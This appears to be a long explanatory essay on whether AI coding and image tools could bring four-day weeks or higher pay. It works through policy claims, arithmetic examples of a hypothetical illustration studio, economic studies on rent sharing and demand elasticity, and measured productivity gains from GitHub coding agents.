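# Whether productivity gains from AI coding and image tools lead to shorter weeks and higher pay

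## The claims and the arithmetic of a four-day week

A four-day week usually means working 32 hours over four days for the same weekly pay as 40 hours over five. It differs from a compressed week, in which employees fit the same 40 hours into four long days. Unions and campaigners wanted shorter weeks, for reasons such as rest and family life, well before generative AI, which is software that produces text, program code or pictures from a written request. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, AI companies, executives and politicians have also argued that these tools can save enough working time for people to have the fifth day off, or take home more money, without their employers producing any less.

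Most trials of the four-day week follow the 100:80:100 model, which the World Economic Forum (2025) describes as 100% of the pay for 80% of the time, with 100% of the output. More than 2.7 million people in Britain report that they already work four days. The argument that AI tools could shorten the week for everyone else depends on how much time the tools save and who gets that time.

### Who claims what

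OpenAI included the four-day week in a 13-page policy paper on April 6, 2026, alongside proposals for higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. In a passage quoted by NDTV, OpenAI asks governments to encourage employers and unions to run temporary pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss in pay. The pilots would have to "hold output and service levels constant". The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both. OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

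On September 8, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, reintroduced a bill that would lower the weekly threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32. They base their case on what workers are owed. In *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), Takano's staff put the rise in American workers' productivity since 1979 at 93.2% and the rise in wages at 33.7%. On this view, AI will widen the gap unless Congress acts. Sanders wants the money from AI to "benefit working families, not just a handful of billionaires and corporate CEOs", according to his office's release, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*. His staff also write there that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago, which is hard to square with Takano's 33.7% unless the two offices measure pay differently.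 Sanders had earlier said on Joe Rogan's podcast that an employer who gives a worker AI should cut the worker's week to 32 hours "instead of throwing you out on the street", as quoted in Axios's *The four-day workweek gets a new booster*.

Much of the scholarly backing comes from Juliet Schor, an economist and sociologist at Boston College who leads research on four-day-week trials. In testimony to a Senate committee, Schor (2025) argued that most companies can bring in AI without consulting their workers or sharing the gains. She reasoned that if AI removes a good part of the work while the standard week stays at 40 hours, employers will need fewer people, so a shorter week is also a way to prevent layoffs. She told the senators that the country would not get to a shorter week "without government help". But in a Washington Post passage that Slashdot reproduces, she expects the labour savings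 to be so large that firms will shift "in an evolutionary way". The two statements are compatible only if some firms shift early and the rest follow because of legislation.

Business leaders have made the boldest predictions. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, expects a working week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has raised the possibility of a two-day week. Eric Yuan, the chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, has also predicted a shorter week.

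These statements make three different claims. Whether AI *could* permit a shorter week depends on what the tools can do, whether it *will* depends on how employers, unions and legislators behave, and whether it *should* depends on who deserves the gain. Dimon and Gates are predicting that it will. Sanders and Takano argue that it should, and their bill suggests they don't expect the change to happen by itself. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate at the London School of Economics, was describing what is possible when he said in 2023 that "we could move to a four-day week easily". *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers* (Prakash, 2023) pairs that remark with a more guarded one from Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford. Frey said that any technology that raises productivity can in principle let people work less, but that whether they do is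 an open question. In the twentieth century people took much of the gain as income.

Dan Schawbel, who runs a workplace research firm and has followed four-day-week trials for seven years, agrees that AI could and should shorten the working week but rejects the claim that it will. Schawbel (2026), *AI will not give you Fridays off*, describes a company whose employees used to process two reports and can now process three. Their managers rarely send them home early and instead assign a fourth report. The paper also quotes Mark Dixon, whose company IWG rents out flexible office space. Dixon expects a shorter week "no time soon" because businesses cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and cannot pass the cost on to customers. Schawbel thinks the outcome depends on labour law, union strength and the balance of power at work, and that "technology is the least complicated variable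 in that equation". His own survey supplies the best evidence for this. Employees told his firm that AI saves them more than ten hours a week, which is over a day of a 40-hour week, yet they have not gained Fridays off. These are workers' own estimates and may well be too high, but if they are even roughly right, something other than the tools is preventing a four-day week.

Robert Reich, a former US secretary of labor, can imagine hours falling but expects pay to fall with them, as Wilkins reported in *Economist Warns That the Poor Will Bear the Brunt of AI's Effects*. He says the outcome "comes down to who has the power". A shorter week with less pay would not be the four-day week that OpenAI or Sanders describes.

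### Productivity, pay and the labour share

A few terms and an example help explain how Reich's four-day week differs from Sanders's. Productivity is output per hour worked. Pay can mean hourly or weekly pay, and the difference matters a great deal when hours change. The labour share is the part of a company's or country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.

For example, a designer might work 40 hours a week for $1,200 and bring in $2,000 after the cost of materials. Her productivity is $50 an hour, her pay is $30 an hour, and the labour share is 60%. If an image tool lets her finish the same work in 32 hours, her productivity rises 25%, to $62.50 an hour. The table shows four possible outcomes, assuming the tool costs nothing and her employer can sell any extra work at the old price.

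| | Hours | Weekly pay | Weekly output | Left for the employer | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $800 | 60% |
| Four-day week at full weekly pay | 32 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $800 | 60% |
| Four-day week at the old hourly pay | 32 | $960 | $2,000 | $1,040 | 48% |
| Five days, same weekly pay | 40 | $1,200 | $2,500 | $1,300 | 48% |
| Five days, hourly pay up 25% | 40 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | 60% |

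Reich fears that a four-day week would cut the designer's pay to $960. Schawbel expects employers to ask for a fourth report, which corresponds to the row where the designer produces $2,500 of work for the same $1,200.

Under the four-day week at full pay, weekly pay stays flat but hourly pay rises by the full 25%, from $30 to $37.50. Pass-through, the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, is therefore 100%. The employer keeps the same $800 as before, and in practice would also have to pay for a software subscription. A 25% raise with no change in hours would leave the employer with $200 more, so an employer who looked only at this week's profit would rank the four-day week last of the four options. Schor replies that this narrow view misses real savings, since firms in her trials report better work, lower turnover and easier hiring. That may be so, but those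 benefits come from the shorter week itself, and a firm could have had them without AI.

Shared prosperity, a phrase close to OpenAI's own, means growth in which typical workers' pay or free time rises roughly in step with productivity. The 25% raise and the four-day week at full pay both qualify. According to Takano's figures, wages nationally rose a little over a third as much as productivity, so growth has not been shared in this sense.

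Advocates often state the last part of 100:80:100 as "100% productivity". The union contract at the fundraising website Kickstarter, which Labor Notes quotes in *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, requires staff on 32 hours to be "still achieving 100 percent productivity". "Productivity" here means total output. Economists usually use the word for output per hour, and by that measure staff who produce in 32 hours what they used to produce in 40 have reached 125%.

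### How much time a tool has to save

Call the time saving *s*: the share of working hours that a tool frees if output stays the same. Work that took *H* hours now takes (1 − *s*) × *H*. The same output divided by fewer hours gives a rise in output per hour of

1/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 requires *s* to be 20%, so output per hour must rise by 1/0.8 − 1, or 25%. A 10% time saving corresponds to an 11% rise in output per hour and a 36-hour week. Conversely, a productivity gain *g* frees *g*/(1 + *g*) of the week. A 20% gain in output per hour therefore frees only 16.7% of the time and leaves a week of 33 hours and 20 minutes. Treating "20% more productive" as "20% less time" underestimates that week by 80 minutes.

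Many people also work more than 40 hours a week. Full-time workers in the United States average around 42, according to Boston College's *Pruning the Workweek*. Cutting that to 32 without losing output would require saving almost 24% of their time, or producing 31% more per hour.

The bigger difficulty is that a tool speeds up particular tasks, not the whole job. Suppose a coding assistant cuts the time a developer spends writing code by 20%, and writing code takes up half of the job. Meetings, planning and talking to customers fill the other half and take as long as before. The assistant then saves 10% of the developer's time, which is four hours of a 40-hour week, or half a working day. To free a full day, it would have to cut coding time by 40%, which means 67% more code per hour spent coding. If a task fills less than a fifth of someone's week, speeding up that task alone cannot free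 a day, even if the tool does it instantly.

Half is a realistic figure for the jobs most open to AI. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that AI could automate around half of the work in the most exposed occupations, those around the 80th percentile of earnings. Roger Kirkness, who runs a software startup called Convictional, moved his 12 employees to a 32-hour week at full pay and credited AI, but he told Axios that the tools speed up writing code but not everything. He also chose the shorter week because he thinks creativity and judgement matter most now, and that rested people have more of both.

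Most forecasts of productivity gains for whole economies are below 25%. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model expect AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.5% by 2035. If workers took all of that as free time, a 40-hour week would shrink by about 35 minutes. Harvey (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs* that the bank's economists expect a much larger gain, about 15%, once employers have fully adopted AI. That would allow a week of just under 35 hours. Both forecasts are averages, so some occupations would gain more. AI tools have also improved a great deal since Goldman's 2025 estimate, which may prove too low.

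But past growth is a reason not to rely too heavily on any forecast. If Takano's 93.2% is right, American productivity has grown since 1979 by nearly four times the 25% that a four-day week requires. Had workers taken all of that growth as time off, at 1979 pay, a 40-hour week would now last less than 21 hours. By this arithmetic, productivity had grown enough for a four-day week long before people had chatbots.

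### Where the 35 million comes from

The most quoted number in the debate is an estimate that AI could let 35 million US workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026) attributes it to an analysis that Schor wrote in 2026 for the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023), of the British think tank Autonomy, had already published the same two figures for the US, and Congressman Takano welcomed the 35 million in a statement that accompanied their study. Schor very probably took the estimate from them. If so, the decade runs from 2023 to 2033, and about a third of it has passed. Although Schor, Autonomy and Takano have all cited the number, it should probably be counted as one estimate.

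Autonomy's researchers combined a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% a year with O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation (Euronews, 2023). Over ten years, 1.5% a year compounds to about 16%. That would cut the average week to about 34.5 hours, still above 32. The 28% work in occupations where the estimated gain is well above average. A second, looser scenario counts everyone whose hours could fall by at least 10%.

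Goldman's 1.5% is a yearly figure, whereas Penn Wharton's 1.5% covers the whole period to 2035. On the lower forecast, far fewer people would reach the threshold for a four-day week.

The productivity threshold may also be too low. In the British edition, Garcia and colleagues write that a 20% cut in working time in London would follow from "productivity gains of 20%". If they mean output per hour, a 20% gain would shorten a 40-hour week to 33 hours and 20 minutes, and reaching 32 hours would require a 25% gain. The American edition's workforce figures are also inconsistent. If 35 million people are 28% of the workforce, the workforce is 125 million. But the looser scenario covers 128 million people, more than that entire workforce, and gives them as 71%, which implies a workforce of 180 million. In that case, 35 million would be 19%. The British figures, 8.8 million at 28% and 27.9 million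 at 88%, are consistent with each other.

The estimate's most important assumption is that workers receive the entire gain as time off, with pay unchanged. In both scenarios, none of it goes to profit, lower prices or extra output. Autonomy's researchers are open about this. Will Stronge, a co-author, told Prakash that the aim was to see what "a full optimization of the tech" would do if people used it for this purpose. The paper, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*, "identifies an opportunity and not a destiny", and the researchers expect adoption to vary with wages, government policy and union membership. Their figure of 35 million is an estimate of what could happen if workers received the whole gain as time off, and it becomes a forecast only when others repeat it without that condition.

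How much the week can shorten depends heavily on how much of the productivity gain reaches workers. Suppose output per hour rises by 25% but only half of the gain goes to workers, so hourly pay rises by 12.5%. An employee can then cut a 40-hour week to about 35.5 hours without losing weekly pay. With the same split, cutting it to 32 hours would require a productivity gain of 50%.

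## How a productivity gain is divided among hours, pay, prices, profit and jobs

A hypothetical studio employs ten illustrators, who each work 40 hours a week for $1,200, like the designer in the earlier example. Together they make 100 illustrations a week, which the studio sells for $200 each. The studio spends $12,000 of this $20,000 weekly income on pay, which leaves $8,000 for overheads and the owner.

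The owner then gives everyone an image tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, most experiments in real workplaces have found productivity gains of 15–30%, and controlled studies usually find 20–60%. Those figures are for particular tasks, but suppose the tool raises the studio's output per hour by 25% across all of its work. The studio can now make the same 100 illustrations in 320 hours, or 125 in the old 400.

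| Use of the gain | Staff | Hours each | Illustrations | Price | Payroll | Left after payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 40 | 100 | $200 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 32-hour week at full pay | 10 | 32 | 100 | $200 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Two fewer staff | 8 | 40 | 100 | $200 | $9,600 | $10,400 |
| More output, with a 25% raise | 10 | 40 | 125 | $200 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| More output, kept as profit | 10 | 40 | 125 | $200 | $12,000 | $13,000 |
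| More output at lower prices | 10 | 40 | 125 | $160 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The last three options work only if the studio finds buyers for 25 more illustrations a week. An owner who can sell them at the old price has little reason to dismiss anyone, because the extra sales bring in $5,000 a week, while dismissing two people saves only $2,400. Each illustrator costs $1,200 a week, the price of six illustrations, and can now make 12 or 13, so keeping her is worthwhile if the studio can sell at least seven of them.

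Executives who are confident of demand plan to use productivity gains to do more work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who cut eight hours of work to two and concluded that "now I can get 20 hours of work". Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, expects to employ more people because he can "put more volume through my business".

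Most firms will probably mix these options. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expect AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over three years and to reduce their own workforce by 0.7%, which implies about 0.8% more output. About half of the gain would therefore go to extra output and half to having fewer staff. If the studio divided its gain the same way, it would have nine illustrators instead of ten and produce about 12 more illustrations a week. British executives who expected cuts thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so the studio might not replace the next person who leaves. The survey is a poor guide to shorter hours because it measured sales per employee, which would not rise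 at a firm that took its whole gain as a four-day week.

### The same hours, shared differently

The studio can get the 320 hours it needs for its 100 illustrations from ten people working 32 hours each or eight working 40. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, makes the same point about whole countries in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). If 40% of workers lost their jobs and the rest worked as before, total hours would be the same as if everyone kept their job and worked three days a week. Most people would call the first outcome a catastrophe and welcome the second. Tabarrok thinks governments have more control over how people share work than over what AI does to the total, and suggests that they declare an "AI dividend" and add public holidays.

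In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), the economist Dean Baker uses a similar argument against Bill Gates, who had told the *New York Times* that AI would take away jobs. Baker starts with 150 million Americans working an average of 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in all. Canadians average 1,690 hours, the French 1,500 and Germans 1,330, so a rich country can choose a shorter year. Baker then supposes that AI raises productivity by a third. Americans could then do the same work in 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 hours each. Baker mistakenly calculates 180 billion hours, or 1,200 each, which would require a productivity gain of 50%. His argument still holds, because 1,350 hours is close to the current German average.

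But the two outcomes are equal only in hours. In the studio, 320 hours cost the owner $12,000 if everyone works a four-day week at full pay, but $9,600 if two people are dismissed, and those two lose their whole income. Tabarrok's three-day week would also be much less attractive at the old hourly pay, since everyone would lose 40% of their wages. Hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds to keep weekly pay the same for 24 hours of work. To get the better outcome, a country therefore has to share out pay as well as work.

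### How much more customers will buy

If the studio cannot sell 125 illustrations at $200 each, it can try a lower price. How well this works depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, shows how demand determines employment in an industry whose productivity is rising. The model in Bessen (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, treats labour as the only cost and assumes that competition keeps the price equal to that cost. The price is then the hourly wage divided by output per hour. Let *A* be the ratio of new to old productivity, which is 1.25 for the studio. If wages stay the same, the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers buy *A*^*e* times as much. Each hour of work also yields *A* times as much, so the hours needed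 change by the factor

*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1).

The results for the studio, with the price down from $200 to $160, vary a great deal with *e*:

| Elasticity *e* | Illustrations sold | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 320 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 112 | 358 | −11% |
| 1 | 125 | 400 | none |
| 2 | 156 | 500 | +25% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more illustrations, but not enough to keep ten people busy for 40 hours a week. With an elasticity of 2, they buy so many more that the studio hires two or three more people. Demand that responds strongly to price is good for jobs, but it also uses up the spare time that would have allowed a shorter week.

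Bessen's historical estimates, which he calls very rough, show that elasticity can fall sharply as a product gets cheaper. For cotton cloth it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price fell, they also bought it for many other uses, such as curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed far more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts raised sales little, and jobs disappeared. The studio's future depends on whether lower prices would greatly increase demand for illustrations, as they did for cloth in 1810, or barely affect it,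 as in 1995.

The effect on hours depends heavily on the assumption that labour is the only cost. In the studio, pay accounts for $120 of the $200 price of each illustration. The tool cuts pay to $96, and if the other $80 stays the same, the price falls only to $176. An elasticity of 2 would then raise hours by about 3% instead of 25%, and any elasticity below about 1.75 would reduce them. In businesses with large costs other than labour, demand has to respond considerably more to price than the formula implies before a tool creates jobs.

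Bessen also assumed that AI would help people do their work and rarely replace them, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is now. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, AI does about a third of the work and unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although Bessen's formula would predict more work at that elasticity. Firms do not grow enough to place all the AI applicants in new positions, so they use some of them to replace people. At an elasticity of 4, AI does a similar share of the work, but firms grow much more and unemployment rises by only 0.7 points.

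A demand curve for one product leaves out products that nobody sells yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models hours on existing and new products separately. In its model, total hired hours first fall by 0.07% and take about four years to recover. New products eventually raise them slightly above where they would have been without AI. A worker who loses a job in the first year may not be the one who gets a new job later.

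### How much free time workers would choose

Suppose instead that the studio passes on the whole gain by raising pay from $30 to $37.50 an hour, and lets the illustrators choose their own hours. The raise encourages them to work less because they can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. It also encourages them to work more because each hour off now costs them more in lost earnings, which is called the substitution effect.

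An illustrator might have 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time, and need $600 a week for rent and food. If she worked all 80 hours, she would earn more than she needs. She chooses to earn a third of that surplus to spend on extras, and gives up the rest for time off. At $30 an hour, she could earn $2,400, which is $1,800 more than she needs. A third of that is $600, so she works 40 hours for $1,200. At $37.50 an hour, she could earn $3,000, which is $2,400 more than she needs. A third of that is $800, so she works 37 hours and 20 minutes for $1,400.

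A hypothetical $300 weekly charge, introduced with the raise, separates the two effects. A 40-hour week would still leave her with $1,200, so she would be no richer than before, but an hour off would cost her $37.50. With the same preferences, she would work 42 hours and 40 minutes, so the substitution effect adds 2 hours and 40 minutes. Removing the charge makes her richer, and she cuts her week by 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is the income effect.

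Even though the income effect is twice as large here, she takes only a third of the eight hours she could have taken off. She would choose a 32-hour week only if she wanted no extra money. With no fixed bills and an even split between spending and free time, the effects would cancel out and she would stay at 40 hours. The income effect has generally been stronger in rich countries over the past 150 years, but its size is uncertain enough to change the forecast. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that AI raises total hours by 2.31% after 15 years if the income effect is left out, but lowers them by 0.57% if the effect is stronger than in the main scenario.

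Real employees can rarely choose their hours this freely. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2023) inferred the hours people wanted from the jobs they chose to move to. Actual and preferred hours differed by about 15% on average, and people usually worked less than they wanted. They would have needed 12% higher pay to be as well off as with their ideal hours. The published version (2026) uses records from Washington and finds that prime-age workers would give up only 50–60% of an hour's pay for another hour off.

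These results suggest that the average worker would choose a raise over a four-day week if offered the choice. At $37.50 an hour, a worker who takes Fridays off instead of a raise gives up $300 a week, but by the Washington estimate the free day is worth at most $180 to an average worker. The average is a weaker guide to salaried designers and programmers who already work 40 hours or more, because low-wage workers faced the tightest limits on their hours and many of them probably need more work.

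### Who can bargain for a share

So far, nothing has forced the owner to raise pay. If new illustrators will come for $1,200 a week, the studio can keep all $5,000 from its extra sales. In economics, a rent is the surplus a firm earns above what it needs to stay in business, and rent sharing means paying part of that surplus to employees. In a simple version of the theory, an employee earns what she could get elsewhere plus a fraction of the firm's surplus per worker. The fraction is larger if she would be hard to replace.

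Patents offer a good way to measure how a gain is divided, because a patent can make one firm suddenly more profitable than similar firms. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used US tax records to follow firms that applied for their first patent between roughly 2001 and 2011. It compared firms whose applications were initially allowed with firms whose applications were initially rejected in the same year and area of technology. The two groups had similar results before the decision, so the patent is very probably the reason they later diverged. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus, defined as pay plus operating profit, by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of every extra dollar. The median firm had 17 employees, not many more than the studio.

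If the studio sold 125 illustrations at the old price, its surplus would rise by $500 per employee each week. If employees received 30 cents of each extra dollar, each illustrator would earn another $150 a week, a raise of 12.5%. Pass-through would be one half, as in the earlier example of a 35.5-hour week. Kline and colleagues also express their result as an elasticity of 0.35, meaning that a 10% rise in surplus raises pay by about 3.5%. By that measure, each illustrator would get only $105 more. The two results differ because the studio's labour share is smaller than the share Kline and colleagues' estimates imply for the patenting firms.

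At the patenting firms, people who were employed at the time of the application and stayed captured about 61 cents of each dollar of surplus, worth some $7,800 a year, while starting pay for new hires did not detectably change. Most of the gain went to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, and the firms also became better at keeping their higher earners. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms share their surplus with people who are expensive to replace, and they estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. AI tools could reduce that cost. If newcomers with an image tool can do work that once required ten years' experience, a studio has less reason to pay experienced staff more.

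A larger surplus does not always lead to higher pay either. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, so firms have to pay more for careful work. Some firms settle for passable work at low pay, and both wages and profits can fall. This result depends on the assumption about effort, which the researchers defend with experiments in which AI helped weaker workers the most.

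Employees who are easy to replace individually can be very hard to replace all at once. If all ten illustrators threatened to stop work, they would put the studio's entire income at risk. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, considers unions the main reason that Americans shared widely in the productivity growth of 1947 to 1973. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that strengthened employers, and little of it to technology. Union power can change how a firm divides its surplus, but it is much less effective when customers have already received the gain through lower prices.

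### What competitors leave for the studio

Any studio can subscribe to the same image tool. Suppose the ten illustrators have moved to a 32-hour week at full pay when a rival with the tool cuts its price to $160 per illustration. Their studio has to match that price to keep its customers, so its 100 illustrations now bring in only $16,000. After payroll, the owner has $4,000, half of what remained before anyone had the tool. Going back to 40 hours would restore the old $8,000 if the studio could sell all 125 illustrations. Mark Dixon's objection that businesses cannot afford full pay for fewer hours is strongest in a market like this, even though every illustrator has become 25% more productive.

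Customers then receive the gain. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. The estimate applies more directly to the company that makes the image tool than to a studio that buys it. But a studio whose competitors can all buy the same tool will probably not keep its extra profit for long either. If Nordhaus is right, most gains do not stay inside the firm, and Kline and colleagues measured how workers share only those that do.

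But an average over five decades may be a poor guide to AI. According to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), part of the gain will go to the owners of computing capacity, energy, data and other inputs if these are scarce. Price competition between studios does not reduce that part, and studios may even pay for it through higher subscription fees. A studio with a distinctive style or loyal clients can also keep its price above $160 for some time, which leaves money for its staff to bargain over.

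Lower prices can improve workers' standard of living even if their hourly pay doesn't rise. If everything became 20% cheaper, 32 hours at the old $30 an hour would buy as much as 40 hours did before. But an illustrator spends very little on illustrations, so cheaper pictures save her clients a little money and barely affect her rent. For lower prices to make up for the pay lost in a four-day week, AI would have to make housing, food and health care cheaper as well.

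*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competition can also push firms to cut more jobs than is good for them as a group. A firm that replaces an employee saves her whole wage, while other firms bear most of the loss when she has less to spend. More capable AI increases these excess job cuts, because every firm automates further hoping to take customers from the others, and none succeeds when they all do the same. Bessen's formula leaves out this effect because it describes one small industry and holds customers' incomes constant. *The AI Layoff Trap* counts spending in dollars, so it understates what people gain when a dollar buys more.

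### Salaries, hourly wages and piece rates

A salaried illustrator on $1,200 a week loses no pay if she finishes early, but the studio owner decides what she does with the time she saves. If her contract covers five days, the owner can give her more illustrations to do on Friday without paying her more, though she may keep some of the time for herself if nobody is watching closely. Her chance of a shorter week therefore depends mainly on bargaining and on whether the studio has more work for her.

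If the studio pays her by the hour, the same tool can cut her income immediately. When the studio sends her home after 32 hours, she loses $240 a week and needs a 25% raise to earn what she did before. She has good reason to worry about a tool that a salaried colleague might welcome. More demand for illustrations would help her a great deal by restoring her hours, even if her hourly pay never rose.

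A freelancer who charges by the piece is in a better position at first. At $120 per illustration and ten illustrations a week, she also earns $1,200. With the tool she can finish on Thursday and take Friday off without asking anyone, so she keeps the whole gain apart from the subscription she pays for. She is also the first to lose that gain. When other freelancers become equally fast, competition can push the rate down to $96, and she has to make 12 or 13 illustrations over five days to earn $1,200. If clients want only ten, she works four days and earns $960, which is the outcome Reich fears.

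Her position is worse still if clients can do without her. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls with the price of AI as the technology improves, even though the economy as a whole gains. Freelancers whose skills clients need in order to use AI can benefit. Yotzov and colleagues review a study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025), which found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24%.

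## How much more software AI coding tools produce

The studio's 25% gain was an assumption. Programmers' gains are easier to measure, because GitHub, the main website for shared software projects, keeps a dated record of every change. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that researchers hear of programmers doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Measured gains range from nothing to about seventeenfold, depending on which stage of the work researchers count.

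### From a line of code to a program in use

A developer who adds a payment button to a shop's app might write 200 lines of code in four files. She saves related changes together as a commit, and may make three commits before the button works. She then submits the commits for review as a pull request. Her colleagues ask for a correction, then merge the pull request into the repository, which holds all the project's code. Customers must install the next release, a new version of the app that may contain 30 other pull requests, before they can use the button.

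AI tools first helped developers write lines of code and now help with later steps in producing software. GitHub launched Copilot in 2022 as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next few lines while the developer types. Since early 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have been able to edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Other agents work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request. People still have to decide when a release is ready and find users who want it.

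### How the gain shrinks along the way

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at each stage. It combines public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used which tool. Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The study therefore pairs each adopter with a developer who had recently been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. It uses the earlier year because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. It then estimates the gain by subtracting the partner's change in output from the adopter's, a method called difference-in-differences.

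The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
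| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro were more active at first, but the increase soon faded. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, still made 23% more commits months later. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself, so a developer's general enthusiasm could probably add at most 23% to the AI figures. Supervised agents raised commits by far more, 109%.

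The 180% gain in commits is a sum of estimates from different groups, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. It also averages each developer's percentage gain, so a hobbyist counts as much as a professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but their combined output rises by only 11%. The most active quarter of developers, who averaged at least 20 commits a week, gained 21% from autocomplete, 62% from supervised agents and 7% from autonomous ones, for a total of 90%, half the overall figure. This group probably includes most of the full-time professionals, whose employers would have to grant any four-day week.

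Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to add their own work, such as reviewing a pull request, to what arrives from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra review, while above one, plentiful code could largely make up for a lack of reviewers. The researchers estimate 0.25, which is close to needing code and review in fixed proportions.

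In their model, suppose that the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. The weight of 0.75 means that a 1% increase in incoming work from its old level raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, compared with the measured 10%.

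The same formula implies that an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only 9.4%. Tripling the code has already produced nearly all of that gain. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice this limit, because they also help with commits and pull requests. Future tools could raise releases much more if they made review and testing faster.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two parameters to match five numbers. The model also keeps human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Her team may then release more software, but she has used the hours she could have taken off.

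Demirer and colleagues also used app store data to check whether people use the additional software. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and releases on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

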